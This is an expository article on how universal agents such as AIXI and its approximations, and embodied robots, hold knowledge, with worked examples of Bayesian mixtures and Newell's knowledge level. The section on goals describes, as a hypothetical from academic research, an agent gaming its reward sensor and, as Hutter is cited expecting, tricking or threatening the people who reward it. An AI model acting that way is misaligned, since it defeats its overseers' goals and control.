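# Knowledge representation in universal agent theories and in accounts of embodied minds

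## What it means for an agent to represent knowledge

Knowledge representation is the form in which an agent holds what it knows, and the operations that form allows. A street map and a list of turn-by-turn directions can both get a driver to the same address, but only the map helps when a road is closed. In artificial intelligence, the term has mostly meant logics, rules, networks of concepts and similar notations for programs that reason. The same issue arises in theories without such notations, the best known of which is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally rational agent. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes AIXI as more a formal definition than an algorithm. It specifies what the agent does with its whole record of inputs, but not how a finite machine would store or search that record. Theories of embodied minds start instead with a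 physical agent, and in some of them part of what the agent knows lies in its limbs, its sensors or the room around it.

### A robot and two doors

In all of these theories, an agent is a system that receives inputs from an environment and sends actions back to it. For example, a delivery robot might reach the end of a corridor with two identical doors, one that stays locked and one that is unlocked but sticks, so a push opens it only four times in five. In each cycle, the robot performs an action (push left or push right) and receives a percept (the door opens or it doesn't). The history is the full sequence of actions and percepts. A policy is the rule that gives the next action from the history, or from whatever internal state the robot keeps instead.

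The position of the lock is a hidden state because it affects what happens but the camera does not show it. The doors look the same whichever one is locked, so a policy that used only the current camera image would keep pushing the same door every morning, or choosing at random, however often it had failed. The robot has to store some information from earlier cycles. The crudest solution is to store everything, but with two actions and two percepts, ten cycles allow $4^{10}$ histories, a little over a million, and a policy written as a table would need a row for each.

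A belief state is far smaller. It is a summary of the history that says how likely each hidden state is, and here one number will do, the probability $b$ that the left door is the locked one. Suppose $b$ starts at one half and a push on the left door fails. A locked door always fails and the unlocked one fails one time in five, so Bayes' rule gives

$$b = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83.$$

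A second failure at the same door raises $b$ to about 0.96, but one failure at each door returns it to its starting value of one half. Two different histories then lead to the same state, and a function that merges histories like this is a state abstraction. In the standard theory of decisions with hidden states, this merging loses nothing the agent needs, because the belief state is enough to calculate the expected value of every later action. Sometimes the agent needs even less than the belief state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1996), in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, showed how to extract, in some cases, a finite-memory controller from the solution to such a problem. Once a door has opened, our robot needs only one bit to record which door it was.

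The belief state summarises the history only relative to a world model, meaning something in the agent, or derivable from it, that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. Here the model consists of the fixed lock and the one-in-five sticking rate. If the robot is unsure of the sticking rate, a failure at each door is no longer equivalent to no experience, because it is evidence that the unlocked door sticks a lot. The number $b$ doesn't record this evidence. This matters for universal agents, because an agent with doubts about its model has a reason to keep more of the history, and one that starts with no particular model has a reason to keep all of it.

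### Newell's knowledge level

The robot might hold the same fact as a long log, a probability or a single bit, and an observer in the corridor often could not tell which. Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, proposed a way of describing agents that ignores the difference. (The journal version of 1982 is the form in which the theory usually carries its date.)

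Newell pointed out that engineers already describe computers at several levels, from electrical devices through circuits and logic up to programs with their data structures, which he called the symbol level. Directly above it he added the knowledge level, where a system is an agent with a body, a set of goals and some knowledge. A single law, the principle of rationality, governs the agent's behaviour: if the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Knowledge is whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that its behaviour follows from this principle. For example, the robot pushes the right-hand door because its goal is to deliver the parcel and it knows that the left-hand door is locked. This explanation makes no reference to bits or logs. Newell wrote that at this level there is "no notion of how knowledge is held". He preferred not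 to call the agent's knowledge a memory, because it has no capacity limit or structure and the agent never loses it.

Newell distinguished an agent's knowledge from the data structures that represent it, using a chess position as his example. The board is finite, but an outside observer can't put a bound on the facts about it that might matter to a good player, such as whether the queen can take the pawn, or whether it could if the bishop moved or the rook were taken. The player works these facts out as needed, so the player's knowledge is a potential that an active process draws on, and no finite list captures it. Representations are the symbol-level structures and processes that realise this potential, a relation Newell summarised as "Representation = Knowledge + Access".

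Accessing knowledge takes computation, and another of his examples illustrates how much. The task is to decide whether dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Two solvers start from the same rules. One represents the task as all the ways of laying dominoes and faces a hopeless search. The other counts colours and quickly sees that the covering is impossible, because every domino covers one black and one white square, but the missing corners share a colour, which leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other.

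Newell called the knowledge level radically incomplete. It works well for predicting that a person will find the way to their own bedroom, but poorly for predicting whether they still remember a telephone number they have just looked up. He illustrated this incompleteness with Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides the rival who would marry her lover. She signals him towards one door, but a full account of what she knows and wants doesn't settle which. Newell concluded that describing an intelligent system also requires the symbol level, so both sides of the later argument about universal agents can cite him in support.

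### Five roles of a representation

*What is a Knowledge Representation?* (Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits, 1993) gives the most useful account of what the symbol level adds to knowledge, describing five roles that a representation plays.

Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993) described a knowledge representation as a surrogate, something inside the reasoner that stands in for things outside it. A program that plans the assembly of a bicycle works on surrogates for wheels and chains, so it can work out the consequences of an action without taking it. These surrogates are always imperfect, because only the bicycle itself could represent the bicycle with perfect accuracy. They argued that any agent that reasons long enough and broadly enough about the natural world will therefore reach some false conclusions, even if its logic is sound.

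A representation is also a set of ontological commitments, or a choice of the terms in which to see the world. An engineer can treat a circuit as components joined by connections along which signals travel instantly, or as a medium through which electromagnetic waves move at finite speed. The robot's number $b$ commits it to exactly one lock that never moves, so $b$ cannot represent a caretaker who swaps the lock at night.

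A representation also carries a partial theory of intelligent reasoning, including which inferences it permits and which it recommends. From a statement A, logic permits "A and A", then "A and A and A", and so on without end, so a program that drew every permitted inference would make no progress. A related role is to serve as a medium for efficient computation, because the way a designer organises information makes some inferences easier to compute than others. Lastly, a representation is a medium of human expression, the language in which people tell a machine about the world. Davis and colleagues thought such a language would still be useful if machines came to invent their own representations, since people could not otherwise learn what the machines know.

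A data structure becomes a representation only when it corresponds to something in the world and is constrained by that correspondence. A graph can generally contain loops anywhere, but a family tree stored as a graph can't have a loop in its parent links, because nobody is their own ancestor. Similarly, the robot's bit represents something only because the rest of the robot's machinery ties it to a door.

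### Programs as hypotheses

A universal agent is defined to do well in every computable environment, so its theory uses computer programs as a language that can state any computable hypothesis about the world. A Turing machine is an idealised, very simple computer. A universal Turing machine can run the programs of every other Turing machine, much as a laptop with the right emulator can run an old console's games.

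The length of a program in bits then measures how complicated a hypothesis is. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) contrasts a string of zeros, which a short program can generate, with an irregular string, which is its own shortest description. A program for a million zeros needs little more than an instruction to print 0 a million times, while a record of a million coin tosses will almost certainly have no description much shorter than itself. If the robot pushed the left door every morning for a year and failed every time, its log would be long but very simple in this sense, because a short program could print it.

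No general procedure can compute these lengths. One can run all the shorter candidate programs side by side and record the length of the shortest one that has printed the string so far, and this record eventually settles on the right value. But some programs never halt, and while a shorter one is still running, nobody can be sure that it won't finish with the right output. Mathematicians call such a quantity limit-computable. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) also traces the incomputability of universal prediction to programs that may not halt.

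Lengths also depend on which universal machine does the counting, the reference machine. Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation*, go through the standard reply. If a program $u$ makes machine $V$ emulate machine $U$, then any program for $U$ also runs on $V$ with $u$ placed in front of it. In terms of complexity,

$$K_V(x) \le K_U(x) + \ell(u),$$

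where $\ell(u)$ is the length of the emulator and does not depend on the string $x$. If the emulator takes 1,000 bits, the extra cost is a tenth of a per cent for an incompressible log of a million bits. For a history of twenty pushes it can swamp everything else, and Potapov and Rodionov grant that the amount of data needed to outweigh the choice of machine can be extremely large in practice.

The last ingredient is a Bayesian mixture, which averages the programs' predictions according to their weights. Under the universal prior, a program of $l$ bits starts with weight $2^{-l}$. Suppose that the doors no longer stick, that the caretaker may now move the lock, and that the robot has found the left door locked three mornings running. One program, 10 bits long, predicts that the left door will always be locked. Another, 12 bits long, predicts that the lock will change sides on the fourth morning.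 (Real programs would be much longer, and there would be infinitely many of them.) Their weights are 1/1024 and 1/4096, a ratio of four to one, so the mixture gives an 80% chance that the left door is locked on the fourth morning. If the left door opens, the first program is ruled out and the second gets all the weight.

### Must a theory of ideal agents say how knowledge is held?

The programs in such a mixture are part of the definition of what the agent should predict. The dispute arises because a machine could make the same predictions without containing any of those programs.

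There is a good case for leaving the encoding of knowledge open. If a definition of ideal behaviour required one particular encoding, an agent that did equally well with another would fail it for no good reason. The shortest route between two towns, for example, is well defined whether a traveller finds it with a map, an algorithm or luck. Hutter's account of knowledge in AIXI is accordingly brief. The agent stores its entire interaction history, the short programs that model this experience constitute its knowledge, and any ontology is implicit in them. Hutter wrote that how short-term, long-term or hierarchical memory would emerge was still unexplored. In terms of Newell's slogan, AIXI has knowledge, but its definition ignores the computation needed to access it, so the choice of representation matters very little.

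A finite mind does pay, and Potapov and Rodionov work out roughly how much. An agent that follows the definition literally searches for programs that reproduce its whole history at once. Suppose instead that the history falls into nearly independent segments, say separate camera images, and that a program $S$ contains what all the images have in common, so that a short description $q_i$ is enough to rebuild each one. The size of the search for all the descriptions together, and for each one separately, is then about

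$$2^{\ell(S)} \prod_i 2^{\ell(q_i)} \quad \text{against} \quad 2^{\ell(S)} \sum_i 2^{\ell(q_i)}.$$

For ten images with 10-bit descriptions, searching for all the descriptions together means considering $2^{100}$ candidates, or about $10^{30}$, while searching for each separately means considering 10,240, leaving aside the shared work of finding $S$. They conclude that representations are an unavoidable heuristic for achieving efficient general intelligence. They also concede that not every history divides up like this, and that if the segments really were independent, the agent could learn nothing about the next one from past ones, so it also needs a model of how the descriptions follow one another. If the segments are even roughly this separable, I think the calculation is very strong evidence that a real agent has to use representations.

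 It gives no reason, however, why a definition of optimal behaviour should mention $S$ at all.

So the two positions are compatible, and some of the disagreement comes from conflating them. For example, *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025), a paper about a version of the programming language Lisp, argues, with several conditions, that if people were close to optimally rational, within the limits of keeping a body alive, their mental representations should approximate those in AIXI. Near-optimal behaviour is not enough to support that conclusion, because different encodings can produce the same behaviour, as the log, the probability and the bit did in the corridor.

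Researchers still disagree about the use of an ideal that ignores limits on computation. Hutter regards AIXI as a gold standard that practical programs should aim for. According to Potapov and Rodionov, most researchers considered universal models interesting but purely abstract. The ideal also still involves some representation, because someone has to choose the reference machine, and that choice favours some hypotheses over others before the agent receives its first percept.

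### Four questions to ask of any agent

We can compare agents as different as AIXI and a delivery robot by asking in what form each holds its knowledge, how it updates that knowledge, where its memory is located, and what part its body plays.

Knowledge can take the form of logs, probabilities or programs, and it can also be explicit or implicit. A world model may be a separate component that an engineer can point to, or it may exist only in the sense that an outsider could derive it from the agent's behavior. Arguments about whether an agent "has" a model often depend on which of these the speaker means.

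Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* distinguishes systems that learn at the knowledge level, meaning that a description of what they know changes over time, from systems that only become more efficient. The robot learns at the knowledge level when it discovers that the left door is locked. If it only re-sorts its log to look up the answer faster, it knows nothing new. Re-sorting would be pointless for an agent with free access to its knowledge, but it may determine whether a real agent gets the answer in time.

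An agent can store memory outside itself. A robot that parks overnight against the door that opened doesn't need an internal record of which door it was, because its position records that. It could also mark the door with chalk, but then anyone could change what the robot remembers by wiping off the mark.

Newell allowed the body to be as complex as one likes and placed that complexity outside the knowledge-level description. Hutter does something similar when he imagines AIXI in a humanoid robot whose camera and microphone supply the observations, whose motors carry out the actions, and whose battery level counts towards the reward. On this view the body is a set of channels, but a body can also change what an agent needs to know. Davis and colleagues remark in a footnote that action can substitute for reasoning, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks built machines without a central model from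 much the same conviction. If the delivery robot had a bumper wide enough to press on both doors at once, it could push them and go through whichever opened, without first finding out which one was locked.

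## AIXI: a complete history and a weighted set of programs

AIXI plans against every computer program that could be producing its percepts, and gives the shortest programs the most weight. Hutter writes the definition in one line. In cycle $k$ of a life that lasts $m$ cycles, the agent takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

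Here $a$ is an action. Each percept consists of an observation $o$, such as a camera image, and a reward $r$, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. $U$ is the reference machine, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of program $q$ in bits. The formula is easiest to read starting from the right.

### Reading the equation from the inside outwards

Each program $q$ is a candidate environment that takes in a sequence of actions and prints a sequence of percepts. The innermost sum is defined for one full sequence of actions and one full sequence of percepts, from the first cycle to the last. The early part of both is the history, and the rest is one possible future. The sum adds up the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ of all programs that print exactly those percepts when they receive those actions. A program that gets even one past percept wrong is permanently excluded.

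The square bracket is the total reward the agent would collect in that future. The formula multiplies this reward by the weight of the programs that produce that future, so a future counts for more when the programs are short.

Each sum over $o$ and $r$ then averages over the percepts that could follow an action, and each max picks the action with the best average. The sums and maxes alternate because the agent sees each percept before choosing its next action, so its plan can make that action depend on the percept. Hutter compares this to minimax search in games, where a player works out the best reply to every possible move. However, the formula averages over the environment's moves instead of using the worst one, because the environment isn't an opponent trying to win. The weights don't add up to one, but dividing them all by the same total would not change which action is best.

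Every $q$ is deterministic, so the mixture represents a random environment, such as one with a door that sometimes sticks, as a family of deterministic programs. Each program carries extra bits that fix in advance when the door will stick. If sticking were like a fair coin toss, ten pushes would take ten extra bits, which would cut a program's weight by a factor of 1,024. But there would be 1,024 such programs, one for each pattern of sticking, so their combined weight would equal that of one program without the extra bits.

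### An example with three programs

Suppose the delivery robot's mixture contains three programs rather than the infinitely many in AIXI's. The robot runs for three cycles and gets a reward of 1 whenever a door opens.

| Program | Length | What it predicts | Weight $2^{-\ell}$ | Normalised weight | After a failed push on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | The left door always opens, the right never | 1/8 | 4/6 | 0 |
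| B | 5 bits | The right door always opens, the left never | 1/32 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| C | 5 bits | The right door never opens, the left only from the third cycle on | 1/32 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

If the robot pushes the left door first, the door opens with probability 4/6. Program A is then the only one left, and the robot pushes the left door twice more for a total reward of 3. If the door stays shut, A is eliminated, and B and C each have half the weight because their raw weights are still 1/32 but the total has shrunk. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs that the history contradicts.

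After the failure the robot has two cycles left. Suppose it pushes the right door. If B is correct, the door opens now and again in the last cycle, for a total of 2. If C is correct, the door stays shut, which refutes B, and the robot can collect 1 from the left door in the last cycle. The average is 1.5. Another push on the left door would earn nothing under either program and would not show which is correct, so the robot would have to guess in the last cycle and could expect only 0.5. Pushing right is worth more partly because it shows which program is correct, and the formula includes this benefit without a separate term for curiosity.

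Working back to the first cycle, a push on the left is worth

$$\tfrac{4}{6}\times 3+\tfrac{2}{6}\times 1.5=2.5,$$

and the same calculation for the right door gives 2. AIXI starts with the left.

### What AIXI holds and what it lacks

The robot in this example uses its history and the weights of the surviving programs. The weights are in one sense redundant, because anyone with the history and the reference machine could recompute them. AIXI therefore has to keep only the history, which it stores in full.

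Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, treats the complete history as the agent's state. Since a history only gets longer, no state occurs twice in the agent's life. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, relies on the agent returning to the same state, or a similar enough one, and repeating what worked last time. AIXI has no measure of similarity between histories. Hutter argues that there is no obvious universal one, and so no effective way to reduce the number of states. The programs, however, do carry over from Monday's push to Tuesday's. Program A connects the two pushes because the same short piece of code predicts both results.

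AIXI's definition has no term for a door or a parcel, and no operation for looking something up or forgetting it. A program $q$ may contain a simulated corridor with two doors and a bolt, but AIXI uses only the percepts the program prints. If a second program of the same length printed the same percepts from a table of numbers, without simulating a corridor, AIXI would give both programs equal weight, and they would affect its choice of actions in the same way.

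The definition also leaves out computation time. Hutter's example is a message encrypted with RSA, a cipher whose public key is the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who has the two primes can read the message, but finding them may take impossibly long. But a program that factors the key by brute force and then decrypts the message is short, so AIXI needs very little data to learn to decrypt, and the task is easy by the theory's measure. Hutter considers this separation of the data an agent needs from the time it spends computing to be one of the key insights that allowed an elegant theory.

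*Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026), which tries to compare agent designs in general, gives a similar picture of AIXI. It separates an agent's workflow from its knowledge. The paper's example is a car assembly line, where the workflow requires the axle to go on before the wheels but leaves open whether a worker tightens the wheel bolts one by one or a robot tightens them all at once. Two agents can share a workflow but hold their knowledge in quite different forms.

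AIXI's workflow, in their working paper, has only four operations: set up a predictor, choose an action, exchange it for a percept, and add the result to the history. They call it monolithic because every decision depends on the whole history and no part could specialise or serve another purpose. They find the knowledge layer much richer, since it contains the stored history, a set of possible environments, the weights on those environments, and the combined predictor formed by mixing them. Only the history and the combined predictor connect to the workflow, so the individual hypotheses affect behaviour only through their pooled predictions, as the simulated corridor did. None of the knowledge layer's five operations selects or deletes an item, although the paper's model of schema-based learning, discussed in a later section, has operations for both.

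De los Riscos and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not yet formalise the conditions that distinguish AIXI from other Bayesian agents, including its preference for short programs. Their conclusion that the knowledge layer is rich therefore rests more on AIXI's informal description than on their mathematics. Because the weights follow from the history, most of that richness is in what AIXI computes rather than in what it stores.

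### Goals about things in the world

An agent that uses its models only to predict percepts can have goals only about percepts. AIXI's goal is reward, which arrives as part of the percept. The people who run the delivery robot want parcels to reach an office, but suppose the reward comes from a sensor on the office shelf. AIXI could then receive the same percepts whether the parcel arrives or someone tapes the sensor down, so it would have no reason to prefer that the parcel arrive.

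One remedy is to define the goal over the contents of the model, such as the position of the simulated parcel, but de Blanc (2011) points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that a learning agent may replace its model. He uses "ontology" for the agent's model of its environment, including the states and objects in it. If the agent defines its goal in one ontology and then adopts another, the goal may no longer mean anything, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic, or do not appear at all, it has to work out what its goal refers to before it can plan.

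AIXI avoids the crisis because the set of possible percepts stays the same whichever program turns out to be right. De Blanc considers this solution unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about changes in the world, the reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate the system that produces the signal. Hutter accepts much of this. He expects that a sufficiently intelligent agent might trick or threaten the people who reward it, but thinks AIXI would probably not tamper directly with its own reward channel, since this is unlikely to help it survive.

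De Blanc also tried to translate a goal from one ontology to another. In his test case, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. Each model of the corridor consists of matrices that give the probability of moving between places under each action, and of each observation in each place. De Blanc searched for a map from the new places to the old ones, and another map back, that would let each model simulate the other. If the agent translates a new place into the old model, takes a step there and translates the result back, the outcome should be close to the new model's prediction for that step. He measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability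 distribution is from another.

He ran a simple search ten times from random starting points. In the best result, both ends of the new corridor matched the ends of the old one, the second place matched the old second, and the fourth matched the old third. The middle place had no counterpart and mapped to the two old inner places with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. Under this map the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, which is the intuitive answer.

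This is close to the easiest possible case, because the two models differ by one place in a row. De Blanc called his method ad hoc, and it is not computationally feasible for large models. AIXI would need a translation into every program in its mixture, including many that contain nothing resembling a place or a parcel. The argument that the theory can leave out representation, because ideal behaviour is well defined whatever goes on inside the agent, therefore works better for some goals than for others. Although an observer can judge the robot by whether the parcel arrives, the robot can plan for that arrival, as opposed to the reward, only if something in its model counts as the parcel.

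### Where the encoding makes a difference

If a goal concerns only percepts, a defender of AIXI can say that the encoding of knowledge doesn't matter, and much of the theory supports this. Converting data from one format to another by a computable, reversible procedure changes their Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. Hutter adds that people could give AIXI extra knowledge in the first few cycles in any format, as long as a short program can interpret it. For example, a floor plan of the building would work as well as a written description.

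The choice of reference machine is the harder test, because AIXI measures the length of every hypothesis in that machine's language. The emulator argument from the previous section, known as the invariance bound, limits the effect. If $c$ bits are enough to emulate either machine on the other, a change of machine raises or lowers the weight $2^{-K(x)}$ of a string $x$ by a factor of at most $2^c$. For pure prediction this is reassuring. Let $\xi$ be the universal prior, and let it predict a computable sequence one bit at a time. Hutter gives the bound

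$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\bigl(1-\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\le \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\cdot K(x_{1:\infty}).$$

Each term on the left measures how far the predictor was from being certain of the bit that actually came next. The sum of these terms is finite even for an infinite sequence, so the errors must approach zero. A 1,000-bit emulator adds at most about 347 to the bound, regardless of the sequence's length.

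Hutter noted in the same work that no comparable bound can hold for agents that act. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed reference machines that satisfy every formal requirement but make AIXI useless.

One of their constructions, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles. If the agent has two actions, the new machine reads the first $m$ bits of every program as a mask, with one bit for each cycle. If the bit is 0, the machine passes the agent's action to the simulated environment, and if it is 1, the machine passes the other action instead. All masks have the same length, so they have the same weight. In the three-program example, a first push on the left opened the door with probability 4/6 and a push on the right with probability 1/6. With the mask, either push opens it with probability 5/12. Because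 each cycle has its own bit, the robot can't learn from experience whether its next action will be swapped. Every policy is therefore optimal, and what AIXI does depends only on how its designer chose to break ties.

Their dogmatic prior is more disturbing. For any computable policy, such as always pushing the left door, Leike and Hutter define an environment that behaves just as the original mixture predicts as long as the agent follows the policy. Once the agent departs from it, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call going to hell. They then mix this environment with the original mixture in the ratio 1 to $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the new environment gets about 91% of the weight and the original mixture 9%.

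They scale rewards so that the best possible life is worth 1. Leaving the policy is then worth at most 0.09, because it earns nothing if the hell hypothesis is true. AIXI therefore stays with the policy if it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. A robot that expects the left door to open one time in five would go on pushing it for the rest of its life, even with an unlocked door beside it. Experience can't correct this, because the two hypotheses predict the same percepts for as long as the robot follows the policy, and the probability of the hell hypothesis stays at 91%.

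Unlike a predictor, which sees the next bit whatever it predicted, an agent sees only the result of the action it took. AIXI's estimate of the reward its own policy will get converges to the true value, but its estimates for other policies may never improve, because it never tries them.

The small size of the emulators weakens the defence further. On Leike and Hutter's figures, four bits are enough to run the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. Every hypothesis in the original mixture therefore keeps at least a sixteenth of its weight, yet the robot still never touches the right-hand door. The two agents behave completely differently even though the constant in the invariance bound is only a few bits.

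These constructions also undo most of the earlier claims for AIXI's optimality. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its reward across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses a different machine. With a suitable machine, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. Hutter had also shown that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. But the same is true of every policy, because for any policy there is some environment that rewards it and punishes its rivals. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory that depends on the choice of machine.

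A defender can reply that these machines are contrived. On the indifference machine, every program has more bits than the agent's life has cycles, and the theorem fails if the life gets longer while the machine stays the same. Neither construction shows that an ordinary programming language would make AIXI behave so badly. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they emulate one another and found that no stable ranking of this kind exists. One could require a short emulator on some trusted machine, but would then have to decide which machine to trust. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp instead has an extra drive to explore. It approaches optimal performance on average whatever the machine, but it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

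The defence therefore holds for stored data but not for the language of hypotheses. It makes no difference whether AIXI keeps its history as a plain log or a compressed one, but the language of hypotheses determines the agent's initial beliefs. In most agents, a designer can change these beliefs and the language separately. AIXI's definition ties them together, so the problem can't be attributed to the beliefs alone.

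### What the theory is for, and what AIXItl changes

Hutter co-wrote the paper with these results, and it says AIXI may still serve as a gold standard. His own case for the theory doesn't depend on anyone building AIXI. In 2003 he observed that unlimited computing power would make it trivial to play chess perfectly but not to drive a car, because nobody had stated exactly what problem the driver has to solve. He offered AIXI as a statement of the problem. Researchers could then derive practical agents from this "supermodel" by restricting the hypotheses, as the context-tree and logical versions in the next section do. He believed AIXI had reduced artificial intelligence to questions of computation, which he agreed were very hard.

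Hutter also allowed more built-in structure than the equation suggests. He wrote that designers should supply special-purpose methods from the beginning to reduce computation, many of them to simplify the agent's inputs and outputs. The need is greater for a robot, which may work perfectly until its battery is almost flat and then stop for good, leaving it too little time to learn about recharging. Hutter concluded that an autonomous robot needs some innate abilities, as animals have reflexes. The robot must therefore know something at the start, and AIXI's definition has room for that knowledge only in the choice of reference machine or in the first few percepts.

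AIXItl is Hutter's computable version of AIXI. It limits computation to $t$ steps per cycle and program length to $l$ bits. Hutter's first idea was to keep the mixture and admit only programs within these limits, but the agent would still have to search every possible future by brute force. He noted that a chess program that does this in a reasonable time plays very poorly.

AIXItl instead searches for policies. Each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward it will earn. Before it starts acting, AIXItl goes through all proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate this reward. In every cycle, it runs each of the remaining programs for up to $t$ steps and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well, measured by these estimates, as any single program within the limits that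 has a short enough proof.

Each cycle takes time of the order of $t\cdot 2^l$. For programs of 50 bits, about six typed characters, there are already up to a quadrillion candidates, and the search for proofs beforehand typically takes far longer. A program that chooses good actions may also lose because it can't prove a good estimate in time. Each program has to be able to continue a strategy that another one started, because the winner can change from one cycle to the next. Hutter compares this to taking over somebody else's game of chess.

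AIXI's programs are hypotheses about the environment, but AIXItl's are complete agents, each with a work tape on which it can keep information from one cycle to the next. Hutter thought that probably every agent of practical interest relies on such stored results. A candidate might use its tape for a map of the corridor, a belief state or a single bit. Because each has only $t$ steps per cycle, a program that can find what it needs quickly has an advantage over one that rereads its whole history. Representation therefore affects what AIXItl does, although its definition favours no particular form. The reference machine also still matters, because each program's estimate is limited to its expected reward under the universal prior. With a dogmatic prior, a program that pushed the right-hand door could not prove an estimate high enough to be selected.

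## Adding learned features and logic to universal agents

AIXI's reference machine fixes the language of its hypotheses before the first percept arrives. A faster agent needs a second language, one that suits its surroundings and that it can change as it learns. Potapov and Rodionov, whose estimate of search costs appeared earlier, gave a formal definition of such a language. A program $S$ is a representation of a collection of data strings if, for every string $\alpha$ in the collection, there are strings $\mu$ and $\delta$ such that

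$$U(S\mu\delta)=\alpha.$$

The string $\mu$ encodes the regularities in $\alpha$, and $\delta$ encodes the noise. For the delivery robot's camera images, $S$ could be a program that draws a corridor with two doors. Then $\mu$ would specify the robot's position and which door is open, and $\delta$ would correct individual pixels.

The definition is very permissive. A program that merely copies its input is a representation of every collection, because $\delta$ can be the image itself. Potapov and Rodionov therefore added a way of ranking representations, the representational minimum description length principle. The best $S$ for the strings $\alpha_1,\ldots,\alpha_n$ is the one that minimises

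$$\ell(S)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}K(\alpha_i\mid S),$$

where $K(\alpha_i\mid S)$ is the length of the shortest description of $\alpha_i$ for a machine that already has $S$. The copying program is short, but the descriptions it needs are as long as the images.

### Why a shared program saves bits and search

For example, three images might each have a 10-bit model that relies on the same 10-bit $S$. If the robot describes each image separately, each description has to include its own copy of $S$, so the three take 60 bits in total. With one shared copy, they take 40. Under the universal prior, the 20 extra bits reduce the weight of the separate descriptions by a factor of about a million.

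The saving in search described earlier remains even when the agent must also find $S$. A search for one 40-bit program that prints all three images has $2^{10}\times 2^{30}$ candidates, about 1.1 trillion. If the agent instead tests the models one image at a time for each possible $S$, it has $2^{10}\times 3\times 2^{10}$ candidates, about 3.1 million. A search for three unrelated 20-bit programs would have the same number, so the agent can find the 40-bit description without testing more candidates than it would for the 60-bit one.

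This works only if the agent knows where one image stops and the next begins. An image-analysis program receives its images one at a time, but a universal agent has a single unbroken history. In a recording of speech, for example, nothing marks the ends of the words. Any division also loses regularities that span the pieces, since the robot's position in one image nearly determines its position in the next. Potapov and Rodionov concluded that representations trade computational complexity for algorithmic complexity, meaning that the search gets shorter but the total description gets longer. They suggested recovering some of the loss with further layers, in which a higher-level program compresses the sequence of models from the level below. Finding the best programs for all the layers at once again requires a great deal of computation. Building them from the bottom up takes less computation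 but is less reliable, because each level's program is chosen without considering the levels above.

Potapov and Rodionov had no corresponding criterion for actions. An agent has to predict its percepts but chooses its actions, so it does not need a compact description of past actions. If the robot has four motor commands, there are $4^{12}$ plans of twelve commands, or about 16.8 million. With three larger actions (go to the left door, go to the right door, push), each lasting four commands, there are only 27 plans of the same length. Those 27 may leave out the best plan, and the description-length principle gives no way to decide which larger actions are worth having. Potapov and Rodionov wrote that this decision requires a criterion that accounts for the computation that the search itself takes, and that nobody had one.

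### MC-AIXI-CTW and its suffix trees

Their paper contains no working agent, but Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) had already built one in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* by restricting the hypotheses much more severely. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, keeps AIXI's weighted mixture for prediction and its search through possible futures for planning. It replaces the programs in the mixture with prediction suffix trees and the exhaustive search with random sampling.

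The agent writes every action, observation and reward as bits, and a prediction suffix tree predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. Starting at the root, the agent chooses a branch based on the last bit, then the bit before it, and so on until it reaches a leaf, which holds the probability that the next bit is 1. Some branches can be longer than others, so predictions can depend on more past bits in some situations than in others.

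Imagine that the caretaker now moves the lock to the other door every night. Each morning the robot finds out which door is locked and records a 1 for the left and a 0 for the right. After five mornings its record is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. A tree with no branches treats these bits as tosses of one biased coin. A tree with a single branching keeps separate counts for the bits that followed a 0 and the bits that followed a 1. A leaf that has counted $a$ zeros and $b$ ones uses the estimate

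$$P(\text{next bit}=1)=\frac{b+\frac12}{a+b+1}.$$

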